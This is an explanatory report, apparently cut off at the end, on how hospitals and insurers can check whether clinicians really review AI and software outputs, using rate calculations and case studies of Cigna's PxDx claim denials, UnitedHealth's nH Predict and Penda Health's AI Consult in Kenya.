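# Checking that clinicians are really involved in AI-assisted health decisions after deployment

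## What real involvement means and when it can be checked

Human oversight of medical AI means that a clinician, or another qualified person, judges what an AI system produces and has the means to change or stop it. Hospitals and insurers use such systems to flag findings on scans, predict which patients will deteriorate, draft clinical notes and sort claims. All of these systems make mistakes, and the usual safeguard is human review. The medical journal BMJ (2026) notes that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before use. These recommendations specify who approves the outputs, but a hospital can find out whether that review makes any difference only after go-live, when the system enters routine care.

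A radiologist might open a head CT scan at two in the morning and find that an AI tool has already outlined a bright region, given it a high probability of haemorrhage (bleeding inside the skull), moved the scan to the top of the worklist and drafted a report. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar tool as a worked example. If the radiologist signs the report, she may have gone through every slice, compared the region with an earlier scan and agreed that it was blood, or she may have looked at the outline, seen nothing absurd and moved on. In both cases the hospital's record shows her name, the time and an approved report, and if the tool was right, the patient gets the same treatment.

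When the bright region is a harmless calcium deposit, a radiologist who reads the slices deletes the finding, while one who reads only the outline sends a patient without a bleed to the neurosurgeons.

The radiologist here is the reviewer, meaning the clinician or other person whose job is to judge an AI output before it affects a patient. Her involvement is meaningful if she has the knowledge, time, authority and practical means to change the decision, and does change it when it is wrong. It is nominal if the hospital records her approval but the approval has little or no effect on the decision. Whether her involvement is meaningful depends partly on what she would do in cases that may not have come up yet, so even a complete file of signatures cannot establish it. According to *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* (2026), a nominal checkpoint can keep an institution compliant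 with procedure while leaving the algorithm's influence largely unchanged.

### The reviewer's roles

*Generating Real-World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) defines human-in-the-loop as an arrangement where a person reviews the AI's output and decides whether and how to use it. For example, a radiologist approves each output before it is used. In a human-on-the-loop arrangement, the system acts first and staff check afterwards, either by sampling cases or by reviewing those the system escalates under preset criteria. An automated caller that phones patients for routine outreach works this way, because no nurse sits in on every call.

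A person may also supervise the system as a whole. In the head-scan example, senior radiologists and safety officers check weeks of aggregated data for clusters of discrepancies or a shift in the alert rate, and can restrict the tool to certain patients or suspend it. Gaube and colleagues call this systemic oversight. They distinguish it from correcting single outputs in real time and from a compliance layer in which officers and regulators enforce legal and contractual duties.

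In practice, the labels are used loosely. *Implementation Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence Translation Into Health Care Practice* (2022), a scoping review, found human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command used as analogous terms for oversight. A single tool can also put the same person in two roles. The head-scan tool reorders the worklist without asking anyone, so the radiologist is in the loop for the diagnosis and, at best, on the loop for the queue. A hospital's promise of "a human in the loop" may therefore not cover scans that the tool leaves at the bottom of the worklist.

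One role also cannot substitute for another. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* (2026) points out that an endoscopist may be unable to inspect the training data, modify a system update or detect drift in the system's inputs alone, so developers and hospitals have to carry part of the responsibility. Any check of involvement should therefore specify whose involvement it tests. For someone who approves each output, the evidence is edits, overrides and time spent. For someone who monitors, Poursoltan and colleagues ask whether the right cases reach staff and whether staff find errors while they can still be corrected. For a supervisor, the evidence is whether a bad trend ever leads to a new threshold, a narrower use or a suspension.

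### Four conditions, and what they leave out

Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen list four conditions for meaningful oversight. In the plain wording of Duke Health's *Comment* (2026), the reviewer needs knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to disagree and a practical way to intervene. *Preventive governance for patient-centred medical AI* (Yu, 2026) cites them by their technical names: epistemic capacity, cognitive space, decisional authority and intervention effectiveness.

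For head scans, knowledge includes the tool's weak spots. Gaube and colleagues mention images blurred by movement, changes after surgery and calcifications. Time depends on the caseload, interruptions during the shift and the number of outputs the tool generates. Authority is easier to overestimate. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* (2026), which used newborn discharge as its test context, found that recognising, documenting or escalating a concern did not necessarily give a person control over the final decision. A junior doctor who can raise a doubt but cannot issue a different report lacks that control.

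Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, warn of "pseudo-options" for intervening, such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace that ignores the person's actions by default. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* adds that the clinician must be able to proceed safely when the system is unavailable. A radiologist who could not get through the night's list without the tool is in a weak position to reject its output.

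A hospital can check most of this from training records, rosters, job descriptions and a trial of the override function, without watching anyone review an output. But the four conditions only give clinicians the opportunity to be involved, and they may not take it. Sterz and colleagues hold that an oversight person is effective if and only if she has causal power over the system and its effects, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control and fitting intentions. The first two largely overlap with the four conditions, but the last two add to them. Self-control, in their sense, includes being able to keep one's attention on the task, and they imagine a job overseeing autonomous vehicles that is so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. Incentives can also affect intentions, and Gaube and colleagues mention productivity targets that reward rapid acceptance of AI outputs. So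 a radiologist may know the tool's weaknesses, have ten free minutes and full authority, and still approve an output without checking it because the last two hundred were fine.

The four conditions are more useful for ruling out meaningful involvement than for confirming it. A reviewer who lacks any one of them is by definition not meaningfully involved, and the hospital needs no further test. If she has all four, the hospital can tell whether she is meaningfully involved only by examining her decisions. Yu makes the general point that safeguards have to work in the circumstances where the patient needs them, and that their existence does not show that they do.

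### Four outcomes and three rates

An AI output is either correct or wrong, and the reviewer either accepts it or overrides it, where an override is any rejection or change. That gives four outcomes. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, use the names correct adherence, detrimental adherence, corrective overriding and detrimental overriding. Simpler labels will do here:

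| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer overrides |
|---|---|---|
| **AI output correct** | A: correct acceptance | B: wrongful override |
| **AI output wrong** | C: missed error | D: caught error |

With A, B, C and D as counts of cases, three rates follow:

- Override rate = (B + D) / (A + B + C + D), the share of all AI outputs that reviewers reject or change.
- Catch rate = D / (C + D), the share of wrong AI outputs that reviewers correct.
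- False override rate = B / (A + B), the share of correct AI outputs that reviewers wrongly reject.

The override rate is the easiest to obtain, because software can log it without anyone knowing which outputs were right. It is also the least informative. Write *e* for the share of AI outputs that are wrong. Then:

override rate = *e* × catch rate + (1 − *e*) × false override rate

The override rate alone cannot determine both a reviewer's catch rate and her false override rate. Suppose the override rate equals the AI's error rate, *e*. A perfect reviewer, who overrides every error and no correct outputs, would produce that figure. So would a reviewer who never opens the scans and rejects outputs at random with probability *e*, since her catch rate and false override rate both equal *e*. The gap between the two rates distinguishes these reviewers. When the gap is zero, the reviewer's decisions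 carry no information about whether the AI was right, however often she overrides it. Poursoltan and colleagues similarly note that minimal editing of AI drafts may reflect an accurate system or too little scrutiny.

Catching errors is not enough, because a reviewer who rejects everything has a perfect catch rate. For a yes-or-no finding, each caught error removes one wrong decision and each false override adds one. By the same algebra, review reduces the total number of wrong decisions only if *e* × catch rate is greater than (1 − *e*) × false override rate. If a tool errs once in twenty cases, the catch rate must be more than nineteen times the false override rate. A hospital may reasonably count a missed bleed as worse than a false alarm, but it still has to weigh caught errors against false overrides.

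To calculate either of the informative rates, someone has to establish which outputs were correct without using the reviewer's own verdict as the standard. Poursoltan and colleagues cite a study of AI that extracted hospital quality measures from records, in which human error accounted for nearly half of the discrepancies between the AI and the human abstractors. Edits to free text can also be miscounted. If a clinician rewrites one sentence of a drafted note but leaves a wrong dose two lines below, the software logs a change even though the error remains. This adds to the override rate when it should be counted as a missed error.

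Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output despite evidence against it, or to miss what the automation did not flag. With head scans, a reviewer may accept a false outline or pass quickly over a scan that the tool left unmarked. Both add to cell C and lower the catch rate. An audit that samples only flagged scans will miss bleeds on unmarked scans, so it will overstate how well reviewers perform.

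Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring correct AI outputs. It adds to cell B and raises the false override rate. It can also be harmful, as when a radiologist dismisses a correct flag and misses a bleed that the tool found. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) links refusing AI advice to people's beliefs that they can decide well alone and that the system's advice is inferior. Frequent false alarms also encourage under-reliance.

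One reviewer can have both of these failings, so a warning against automation bias won't necessarily correct them. *The EU AI Act* (2026), a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, describes confirmation bias, in which clinicians favour the AI's conclusion when it matches their own first assessment and dismiss it when it does not. A reviewer with this habit can have a low catch rate and a high false override rate at once. Telling her to trust the tool less might raise both rates and leave the gap between them unchanged.

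An experiment by Mishra and colleagues found a shift in the opposite direction. They had 240 people judge used-car prices with advice from a system that was right three times in four. Some participants could see the separate assessments that the system had made from the photographs and from the specifications. When those assessments agreed, participants followed the advice more, even though agreement was designed to be unrelated to whether the advice was right. They accepted more of both the right and the wrong advice, so they wrongly overrode the system less often but also caught fewer of its errors. We can't estimate from judgements of car prices how large such an effect would be in radiology, but the experiment shows that a display can change how often people agree with a system without making them better at telling when it is wrong.

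### What counts as effective

Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law requires it. In practice, "deliberate" means that an organisation has to assign people to the role and train them for it. Gaube and colleagues judge effectiveness by whether oversight makes harm less likely and less severe. Sterz and colleagues also aim to reduce risk, but they judge effectiveness by the overseer's powers, knowledge and will.

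The framework then distinguishes three levels, each more demanding than the one before:

- **Handover:** a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. The images never reach the AI server, say, and the radiologist reads the scan without help.
- **Error detection:** the person recognises an inadequate output and decides whether to override it. The catch rate measures success at this level.
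- **Synergy:** the person intervenes on wrong outputs and trusts the system where it works well, up to the point where the two together do better than either alone.

Assessing synergy requires the false override rate. It also requires knowing how well the clinician performs without the AI, which the four-outcome table does not show. Synergy is also a hard standard to meet. Mishra and colleagues cite a synthesis of 106 experiments in which combinations of humans and AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. A hospital should decide which level it is relying on, because a department can be excellent at handover and poor at noticing a plausible mistake.

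Harm is a difficult measure of effectiveness, at least within one hospital, because serious harms are rare and have many causes. A review can fail without the patient coming to harm, for example if a colleague spots a missed bleed an hour later. Decisions come before any harm and occur in every case, so they are better suited to a local check, although the reason for checking is still to prevent harm.

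### From procurement to retirement

A hospital can observe different things at each phase of a system's life. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* (2026) recommends that governance begin before purchase, when a committee defines acceptable uses, reviews the evidence and assigns owners. At that point the hospital can decide who will review, with what authority, and how it would withdraw the tool. Silent deployment may come next, in which the system runs on live cases but nobody sees its outputs. This gives a good estimate of *e*, the system's error rate on local patients, but no information about reviewers. A simulation of the workflow does involve reviewers, but they know it is a rehearsal. The later phases are gradual go-live, routine use, software updates and retirement, when staff have to work without the tool again. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman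 Sebin, 2026) lists deskilling and decommissioning among the effects that researchers have hardly quantified.

A stage review is a check at a set point in this sequence, using criteria the hospital sets beforehand for continuing, changing or stopping use of the system. Reviewers can observe things some time after go-live that no earlier test can show.

Real workload is the most obvious example. A reviewer who catches errors in a quiet training room may not catch them between two trauma calls. The tool also changes workloads. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite evidence that triage can reduce the alerts that reach physicians while transferring the work to someone else. Habits take longer to form, so a test in the first week would not detect them. Sebin and Karaman Sebin report that clinicians accept fewer alerts as notifications repeat, and that they respond less to computer prompts during colonoscopy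 over a sequence of procedures. A long run of correct outputs could plausibly have the opposite effect and lead clinicians to accept outputs without checking them.

Staff turnover is easier to miss. People who attended the launch training leave, trainees rotate, and night work may go to an outside reading service which, as Gaube and colleagues note, may use a different AI system. A catch rate measured among the launch team may not apply to the clinicians who do the work later.

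The software changes as well. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an analysis of FDA-approved radiology AI devices in which 44.9% had undergone version updates, and *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* (2026) warns that evidence for one model version does not automatically support a modified one. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2026) explains that performance can shift even when the code stays the same, because patients, scanners, coding systems and clinical practice change. In a risk model that the US Veterans Health Administration deployed nationally, false positives increased over time. The reviewer's knowledge of where the tool fails, the first of the four conditions, therefore goes out of date without anyone telling her.

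How long after go-live to hold the review is a matter of judgement. Sebin and Karaman Sebin would check how staff use the system before deployment, early after it and again after any workflow change. They leave the thresholds to each institution and acknowledge that nobody has yet validated their scheme prospectively. A later review gives habits time to settle and wrong outputs time to accumulate, which matters because a tool that seldom errs gives few chances to see a reviewer catch an error. But waiting also leaves patients relying for longer on a safeguard that may not work. The reason to fix the criteria in advance is that after six months a department may depend on the tool, and by then almost any catch rate can come to look acceptable.

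## Insurance denials at Cigna: measuring time per case

Sufficient time is the condition for meaningful involvement that is easiest to check from records, because software can log when a reviewer opens and signs each case. In the best-known check of this kind, two US news organisations, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, reported in March 2023 from internal documents that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. Cigna, whose plans then covered about 18 million people, says the figure is inaccurate, and no court has yet ruled on it.

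### From a billing code to a signed denial

The system is called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". A team led by Alan Muney, a former paediatrician who joined Cigna in 2010 to find savings, drew up a list of tests and procedures that the company would accept for particular illnesses. When a clinic sent in a bill, software compared the procedure with the diagnosis. If the pair was on the list, Cigna paid automatically. If it wasn't, the software marked the claim for denial and sent it to a medical director, a doctor employed by the insurer to review claims. Former employees told ProPublica that the directors saw no patient records and signed the denials in batches. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one of them said.

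Cigna built it this way to save money. An ordinary denial, which passes from a nurse to a medical director, could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay small bills without looking at them. In 2014 the company considered adding a nerve test to the list and estimated that it would deny 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. Having a doctor open each file at the usual cost would have used up the whole saving.

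PxDx reportedly worked by rule-based matching. ProPublica calls it an algorithm, while Cigna (2023) replied publicly that the software is neither artificial intelligence nor an algorithm. A program that looks up pairs of codes is an algorithm in the ordinary computing sense, but nothing suggests that PxDx learned from data or made predictions. It is still a precedent for AI review because the arrangement was the same: software proposed a decision and a doctor's signature made it official. Approving outputs unread is riskier with a learned model, though, because its errors are harder to foresee. Anyone with the list of code pairs can work out in advance which claims PxDx will reject.

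### Working through the time test

Anyone auditing reviewers first needs to write down what a review should include. Regulators told ProPublica that they expect medical directors to examine patient records, consult coverage policies and apply their expertise. Cigna's lawyers describe a smaller task in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which each side set out its position. They say that directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim. Their list doesn't mention the patient's file. Much of the dispute is therefore about what counts as a review.

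The auditor then estimates a floor, the least time in which a competent person could open and read that material. To do this, the auditor can time several experienced reviewers on a sample of cases, with a question about each file to confirm that they read it, and take the fastest result. Using the fastest time rather than the average gives reviewers the benefit of the doubt. For PxDx, even a generous floor is far above the reported 1.2 seconds, which is enough to read about five words at a normal speed of about four words a second.

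The auditor then compares the minimum reading time with the logged times. The reported 300,000 denials, at 1.2 seconds each, took all the doctors together 100 hours over two months. If reading a file takes at least one minute, they could have read at most 6,000 of the files in that time, or 2 per cent, even if they spent no time on the others. If each file takes at least five minutes, the maximum falls to 1,200.

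An average can only establish such a ceiling. If directors approved 99 of every hundred claims at 0.2 seconds each, the pace the former Cigna doctor described, and read the remaining one for 100 seconds, the average would still be about 1.2 seconds. The auditor needs the time for each case, which is harder to obtain when claims are approved in batches. If fifty claims have the same time stamp, the fair method is to divide the time since the previous submission by fifty and check whether the reviewer opened any of the files in between. This can underestimate her review time, since she may have read the files earlier or in another program. Overestimates are common too, because a file left open over lunch looks like an hour of careful work.

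The last step is to look at each reviewer's volume, which requires no time stamps. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of the PxDx cases they had cleared, and ProPublica published three directors' totals for the first two months of 2022. Former Cigna doctors said the totals counted denials. The table assumes each director spent forty working days of eight hours on these cases alone.

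| Denials by one director in two months | Total time at 1.2 seconds each | Most time available per denial |
|---|---|---|
| 121,000 | 40 hours | 9.5 seconds |
| more than 80,000 | 27 hours | 14 seconds |
| more than 63,000 | 21 hours | 18 seconds |

The figures in the right-hand column don't depend on the disputed 1.2 seconds. Unless the scorecard is wrong or counts something else, the busiest director could not have spent an average of ten seconds on each denial. The three totals add up to at least 264,000. If they cover the same two months as the 300,000 denials, three people signed nearly nine-tenths of those denials, which a company-wide average would not show.

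Together, the times and volumes can prove that a reviewer read at most a small share of the files she signed for. Her involvement was then nominal, at least if the job required reading them. A defender of PxDx could argue that it didn't. If a policy covers a vitamin D test only for certain diagnoses, a doctor may need to judge that policy once, not 10,000 times. Muney took roughly this view, telling ProPublica that the system identified claims Cigna had a right to deny. He may be right about many of them, since speed alone does not show that a denial was wrong. But on this view, the medical judgement is made when the list is written, and the director adds none by signing a particular patient's denial.

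Time per case can't show that a slow review was a good one. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, received a PxDx denial for a $350 vitamin D test and appealed. A second Cigna doctor reviewed the case individually and upheld the denial because the records contained no earlier vitamin D deficiency, although the purpose of the test was to find out whether he had one. An outside reviewer later read his medical record and found the test justified. The second doctor's review would probably have met any reasonable minimum time. In hospitals too, time per case can therefore only flag reviews that were too fast. It can identify a radiologist who signs a head scan before the viewer has loaded all the slices, but her catch rate has to be measured another way.

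### Cigna's defence and the lawsuits

Cigna told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors rejected claims without examining them, but declined to give details. In a later public reply, the company said that PxDx covers about fifty inexpensive tests and procedures and runs only after the patient has had the treatment, so it denies only payment, never care. Cigna also said that most claims that go through PxDx are paid automatically, that PxDx denials make up less than 1 per cent of all claims, and that Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older and disabled people, uses similar checks. According to ProPublica, however, the checks in Medicare and Medicaid stop payment for wrongly coded claims but do not reject claims on medical grounds.

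These are fair points about how much harm PxDx could do, but they are irrelevant to whether the directors reviewed anything. In its formal answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) again denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether certain services were medically necessary, the judgement that the directors' signatures were supposed to represent.

Patients sued Cigna in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California in July 2023. The court's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025) let part of the case go ahead. Judge Dale Drozd dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits. He also found that three of the six plaintiffs could not challenge PxDx, because Cigna had produced evidence that the system never handled their bills. He let other plaintiffs proceed with claims that Cigna broke its duty to plan members under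 ERISA, the federal law on employee benefits, and that it violated California's Unfair Competition Law.

Cigna had argued that its process complied with state law because doctors approved or denied every claim. The judge rejected this argument, writing that, on the facts alleged, the software made the denials and doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on each could not even provide oversight. Courthouse News also quotes his finding that interpreting the plan to let the software decide while a medical director "pushes the button" conflicts with the plan's plain language. A court at this stage has to assume that the plaintiffs' account is true, so the ruling does not establish that doctors spent 1.2 seconds per claim. It does mean that time per case, if proved, can count as legal evidence that doctors did not really review the claims.

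The allegations have not yet been proven. According to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed in August, two plaintiffs remain, Cigna has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, and the trial is set for 30 November 2027. Hoff (2026) reported in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* that Cigna members asked a California federal court on 30 October 2026 to approve a class of 3 million people. A similar suit is under way in Connecticut.

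### nH Predict: time to read, but little room to disagree

A second group of lawsuits concerns nH Predict, a tool that does make predictions. naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, built it to estimate how many days of rehabilitation a patient will need after leaving hospital, by comparing the patient with about six million others in a database. The details here come from *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, an article in the newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered by Wendell Potter, a former Cigna executive who now campaigns against the industry's practices. The lead case, filed in Minnesota in November 2023, concerns Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man with a broken leg and ankle. UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days, and his family paid for nearly a year of further care until he died. UnitedHealth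 has said the tool is a guide and does not make coverage decisions.

Potter reports that internal documents set a 2023 target for staff to keep rehabilitation stays within 1 per cent of the days the tool projected, and that those who missed the target risked discipline. For a projected stay of twenty days, 1 per cent is less than five hours. If the target applied to each patient, staff could not add even one day to such a stay without missing it. If it applied to the average over a caseload, an employee could lengthen one patient's stay only by shortening another's.

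A time audit would miss this problem. An employee might spend an hour on the file, conclude that the patient needs another week, and still follow the projection because she lacks the authority to depart from it. An auditor would want to compare projected days with approved days, and find out how often staff depart from the projection, whether the departures follow the patient's condition, and what happened afterwards to the staff who made them. Close agreement may only mean that the tool is accurate, but once staff face a penalty for disagreeing, nobody can tell whether they agreed with the projection or followed it to avoid the penalty.

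### What reversals on appeal can show

The widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a "90% error rate" also comes from the Minnesota complaint. As Potter explains, the figure is the share of challenged denials that were later reversed, and the complaint alleges that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed.

Let *a* be the share of denials that patients appeal, and *r* the share of appeals that succeed. Assume for the moment that every successful appeal exposes a wrong denial and every failed one confirms a right denial. The appeals still contain no information about the cases that nobody challenged, so:

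*a* × *r* ≤ share of all denials that were wrong ≤ *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*)

With *a* at 0.002 and *r* at 0.9, the true share of wrong denials could be between 0.18 and 99.98 per cent. The range is narrower for Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers run Medicare benefits. Potter writes that these plans denied 3.2 million requests for prior authorisation (approval before treatment) in 2023, that patients appealed about 12 per cent of the denials, and that more than 80 per cent of those appeals succeeded. With a success rate of 80 per cent, the share of wrong denials lies between 9.6 and 97.6 per cent.

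Narrowing the range requires knowing who appeals. People with strong cases, large bills and a helpful doctor are probably more likely to appeal, and then the reversal rate overstates the error among people who don't. But it can also understate that error, because a patient with an excellent case may be too ill to appeal. For PxDx, ProPublica found a document in which Cigna expected only 5 per cent of people to appeal, and former employees said that many patients would simply pay a bill of a few hundred dollars.

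A reversal on appeal also may not mean that the original denial was wrong. Cigna's lawyers say that its directors would overturn a denial if an appeal supplied information establishing medical necessity, in which case the first reviewer may have been right given the information she had. A wrong denial can be upheld on appeal, as when Van Terheyden's first appeal failed although his claim was good. Even a perfect measure of wrong denials would reflect the insurer's whole process, including its coverage policies, so a careful reviewer who applied a bad policy would score as badly as one who never opened the file.

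A high reversal rate is still a good reason to investigate. Potter cites federal investigators who found that when naviHealth had processed the request for a skilled-nursing stay, plans overturned 97 per cent of appealed denials. A better measure is the share of all denials that are wrong, which independent doctors could estimate by reviewing the full records of a random sample, including cases where the patient never appealed. A sample of about 400 would give an estimate accurate to within five percentage points.

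### What US rules require of the reviewer

The California provision in the Cigna case predates the recent AI laws. It allows only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent to evaluate the clinical issues, to deny or modify a request for care on grounds of medical necessity. Maryland requires insurers' doctors to be objective and flexible in each case, and its insurance regulator told ProPublica that directors who were "truly rubber-stamping" a program's output would have difficulty complying.

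California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, is more explicit. As enacted, it forbids an AI system, algorithm "or other software tool" to deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity, which leaves little room to argue that a code-matching program is exempt because it isn't an algorithm. The licensed professional must decide by reviewing and considering the treating clinician's recommendation, the patient's clinical history and the individual circumstances. Arizona's HB 2175, passed in 2025 and effective from mid-2026, requires a medical director to review each medical-necessity denial individually and forbids relying solely on recommendations from another source. For Medicare Advantage, federal rules require a physician or other suitable professional with relevant expertise to review a medical-necessity denial before the plan issues it. In February 2024, Medicare's regulator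 added in guidance that plans may use software to predict a length of stay but may not end post-acute care based on the prediction alone, as plans allegedly did with nH Predict.

All of these rules specify who must review a case, and most also specify what the reviewer must consider. As adopted, none sets a minimum time per case or requires the insurer to record which documents the reviewer opened. SB 1120 comes closest because it lets the state regulator inspect the software, but the inspection covers the tool, not the doctor's use of it. An insurer can therefore satisfy the paperwork requirements with a signature, and outsiders learn how long the review took only through a leak, a regulator's investigation or a lawsuit. In the California case, the plaintiffs first questioned a Cigna corporate representative under oath in April 2026, almost three years after they sued.

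## AI Consult in Kenyan clinics: auditing records of live use

The reporters who exposed PxDx could count denials and the time spent on them, but without the patients' files they could not tell how many denials were wrong. Researchers studying Penda Health, a private network of 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, had records that let them compare a clinician's notes from before she saw any AI advice with the advice and with her final notes. They also had physicians judge whether the advice was right.

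Clinical officers handle most visits at Penda. They train for three years, complete a one-year internship, and then diagnose and prescribe without a doctor. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends their notes, without patients' names, to OpenAI's large language model GPT-4o and shows the officers the model's comments. At Penda, the clinical officer decides first and the AI checks her decision, whereas the head-scan tool proposes a finding for the radiologist to check. She is still a reviewer, because she has to judge the AI's comments. The AI can err by objecting to good care or by approving bad care.

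### From a button to a background check

In the first version of AI Consult, introduced in February 2024, clinicians had to request feedback by clicking a button in the electronic record and choosing the kind they wanted (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*). They did so in 47 per cent of consultations from July to September 2024. A tool that works only on request can't help a clinician who is wrong and doesn't suspect it.

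In January 2025 Penda replaced it with a version that runs automatically. Whenever the clinician fills in a key field, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, and moves on, the software sends the notes to the model. A green tick means the model found no concern. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern, which the clinician can open or ignore. A red warning, for safety-critical problems, appears as a pop-up that she must acknowledge before continuing, but she does not have to change anything.

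Penda needed several attempts to get the timing right. It first ran the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Early prompts also produced too many red warnings about gaps in the patient's history. Faults like these make even careful clinicians respond to fewer warnings, which looks the same as inattention in a log.

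WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a case in which the tool worked. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, saw a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose and thought he had a cold. The tool displayed a yellow box with advice to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She listened, heard a whoosh, and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a congenital heart defect. A log could have recorded that Njeri opened the box and changed her plan, but the evidence that the AI was right came from the specialist.

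### Harmful advice in the final notes

In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) audited the first version of AI Consult. They randomly sampled visits from July to September 2024 in which clinicians had asked for the most detailed kind of feedback, and analysed 1,469 of the sampled visits. Trained Kenyan physicians read the initial notes, the AI's first response and the final notes. At least one physician assessed each visit, and a second assessed a random tenth of the visits.

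Clinicians made no change that the evaluators could trace to the AI in 917 visits (62 per cent), minor changes in 358 and major changes in 194. An edit log would therefore show that the AI influenced 38 per cent of visits. That figure could mean that clinicians sensibly ignored poor advice or that they barely read good advice. The evaluators' ratings mostly support the second explanation. They rated the AI's response helpful in 86 per cent of visits, and in 362 visits the clinician kept to a potentially harmful plan despite helpful guidance from the AI.

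The evaluators also found actively harmful recommendations in 115 visits, or 7.8 per cent. They rated 37 of these as major safety concerns and 78 as minor. The most common fault was an inappropriate medicine, followed by the omission of an important possible diagnosis. The harmful advice reached the final documentation in 67 of the 115 visits.

"Reached" here is based on the evaluators' reading of the notes. They judged that the clinician appeared to have adopted the harmful advice fully in 25 visits and partly in 42, and had not acted on it in the other 48. If partial adoption counts as a miss, the catch rate was 42 per cent, with a margin of error of about nine percentage points. Penda's own quality team then checked follow-up records and incident reports and found no patient harmed as a result.

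The audit does not establish that the AI caused the 67 errors. The evaluators attributed a change to the AI only if the change matched something specific in the AI's output and differed from the initial notes. Even then, as Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge, the clinician might already have intended the change but not yet typed it. The audit also had no comparison group of visits without AI.

The evaluators' ratings of harmful advice are also hard to interpret. One evaluator contributed ten of the 37 cases rated as major. When the researchers rechecked the 37, many turned out to be judgement calls, and most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong test or treatment that the clinician had already entered. Suppose a clinician prescribes an unnecessary antibiotic, the AI approves it, and she leaves it in. The final notes then contain the AI's harmful advice, although the AI did not introduce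 the error. It failed to warn her and may have reassured her, but she would probably have prescribed the antibiotic anyway.

This may also explain the audit's most alarming comparison, that clinicians followed 58 per cent of harmful advice but only 22 per cent of beneficial advice. A clinician who left her notes unchanged without reading the output would be counted as following any advice that endorsed a mistake and ignoring any that corrected one. Most clinicians did leave their notes unchanged, so inertia, rather than a preference for bad advice, could account for much of the gap. An auditor could test this by separating harmful advice that added something new from harmful advice that approved what was already in the notes.

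The 22 per cent matches the 118 visits in which the AI helped to reduce a risk, divided by the 547 visits whose initial notes raised a safety concern. Counting only the visits with helpful guidance reduces the denominator to 480 (118 plus 362) and raises the share to 25 per cent. The risk was only partly reduced in 51 of the 118 visits, although the abstract describes it as fully mitigated in all of them.

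### Two failures that call for opposite remedies

In the four-outcome table, harmful advice that a clinician accepts is a missed error, and a correct warning that a clinician ignores is a wrongful override. If a clinic urges its staff to follow the AI more often, they will act on some of the good advice they had ignored in 362 cases, but they will also accept some of the harmful advice they had rejected. Urging more scepticism does the reverse. The clinic can't tell which to do from its acceptance rate or its override rate.

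Ignoring good advice was by far the more common failure at Penda in 2024. It was not necessarily the more serious one, because the audit graded harms by severity and a single dangerous prescription can outweigh many small omissions. Each failure may also make the other more likely. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) combined usage data with information from 42 staff. According to Agweyu and colleagues, clinicians in that study lost confidence in the tool when it suggested, for example, drugs that were unavailable or outside the local protocol. A clinician who has seen several such suggestions may ignore the next one even if it is right.

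An audit's findings also depend on who judges the AI. Before the outside audit, Penda's quality team had reviewed 100 randomly chosen cases from the first version and found no unsafe response in the 99 it could assess. If 7.8 per cent of responses had been harmful by the team's standard, the chance of finding none would have been about one in 3,000. If only major concerns counted, at 2.5 per cent, the chance would have been about 8 per cent, so finding none would not have been surprising. The two reviews may therefore have seen similar advice but defined "unsafe" differently. A clinic should write down its definition before anyone starts reviewing cases.

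### Visits left in red

Korom and colleagues studied the second version between 30 January and 18 April 2025. Penda randomly gave AI Consult to half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics, which put 57 clinicians in the AI group and 49 in the comparison group. The paper gives a total of 39,849 visits, but its two groups add up to 39,579. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) lists 20,859 visits for the AI group, while the paper lists 20,589, so two swapped digits probably explain the difference.

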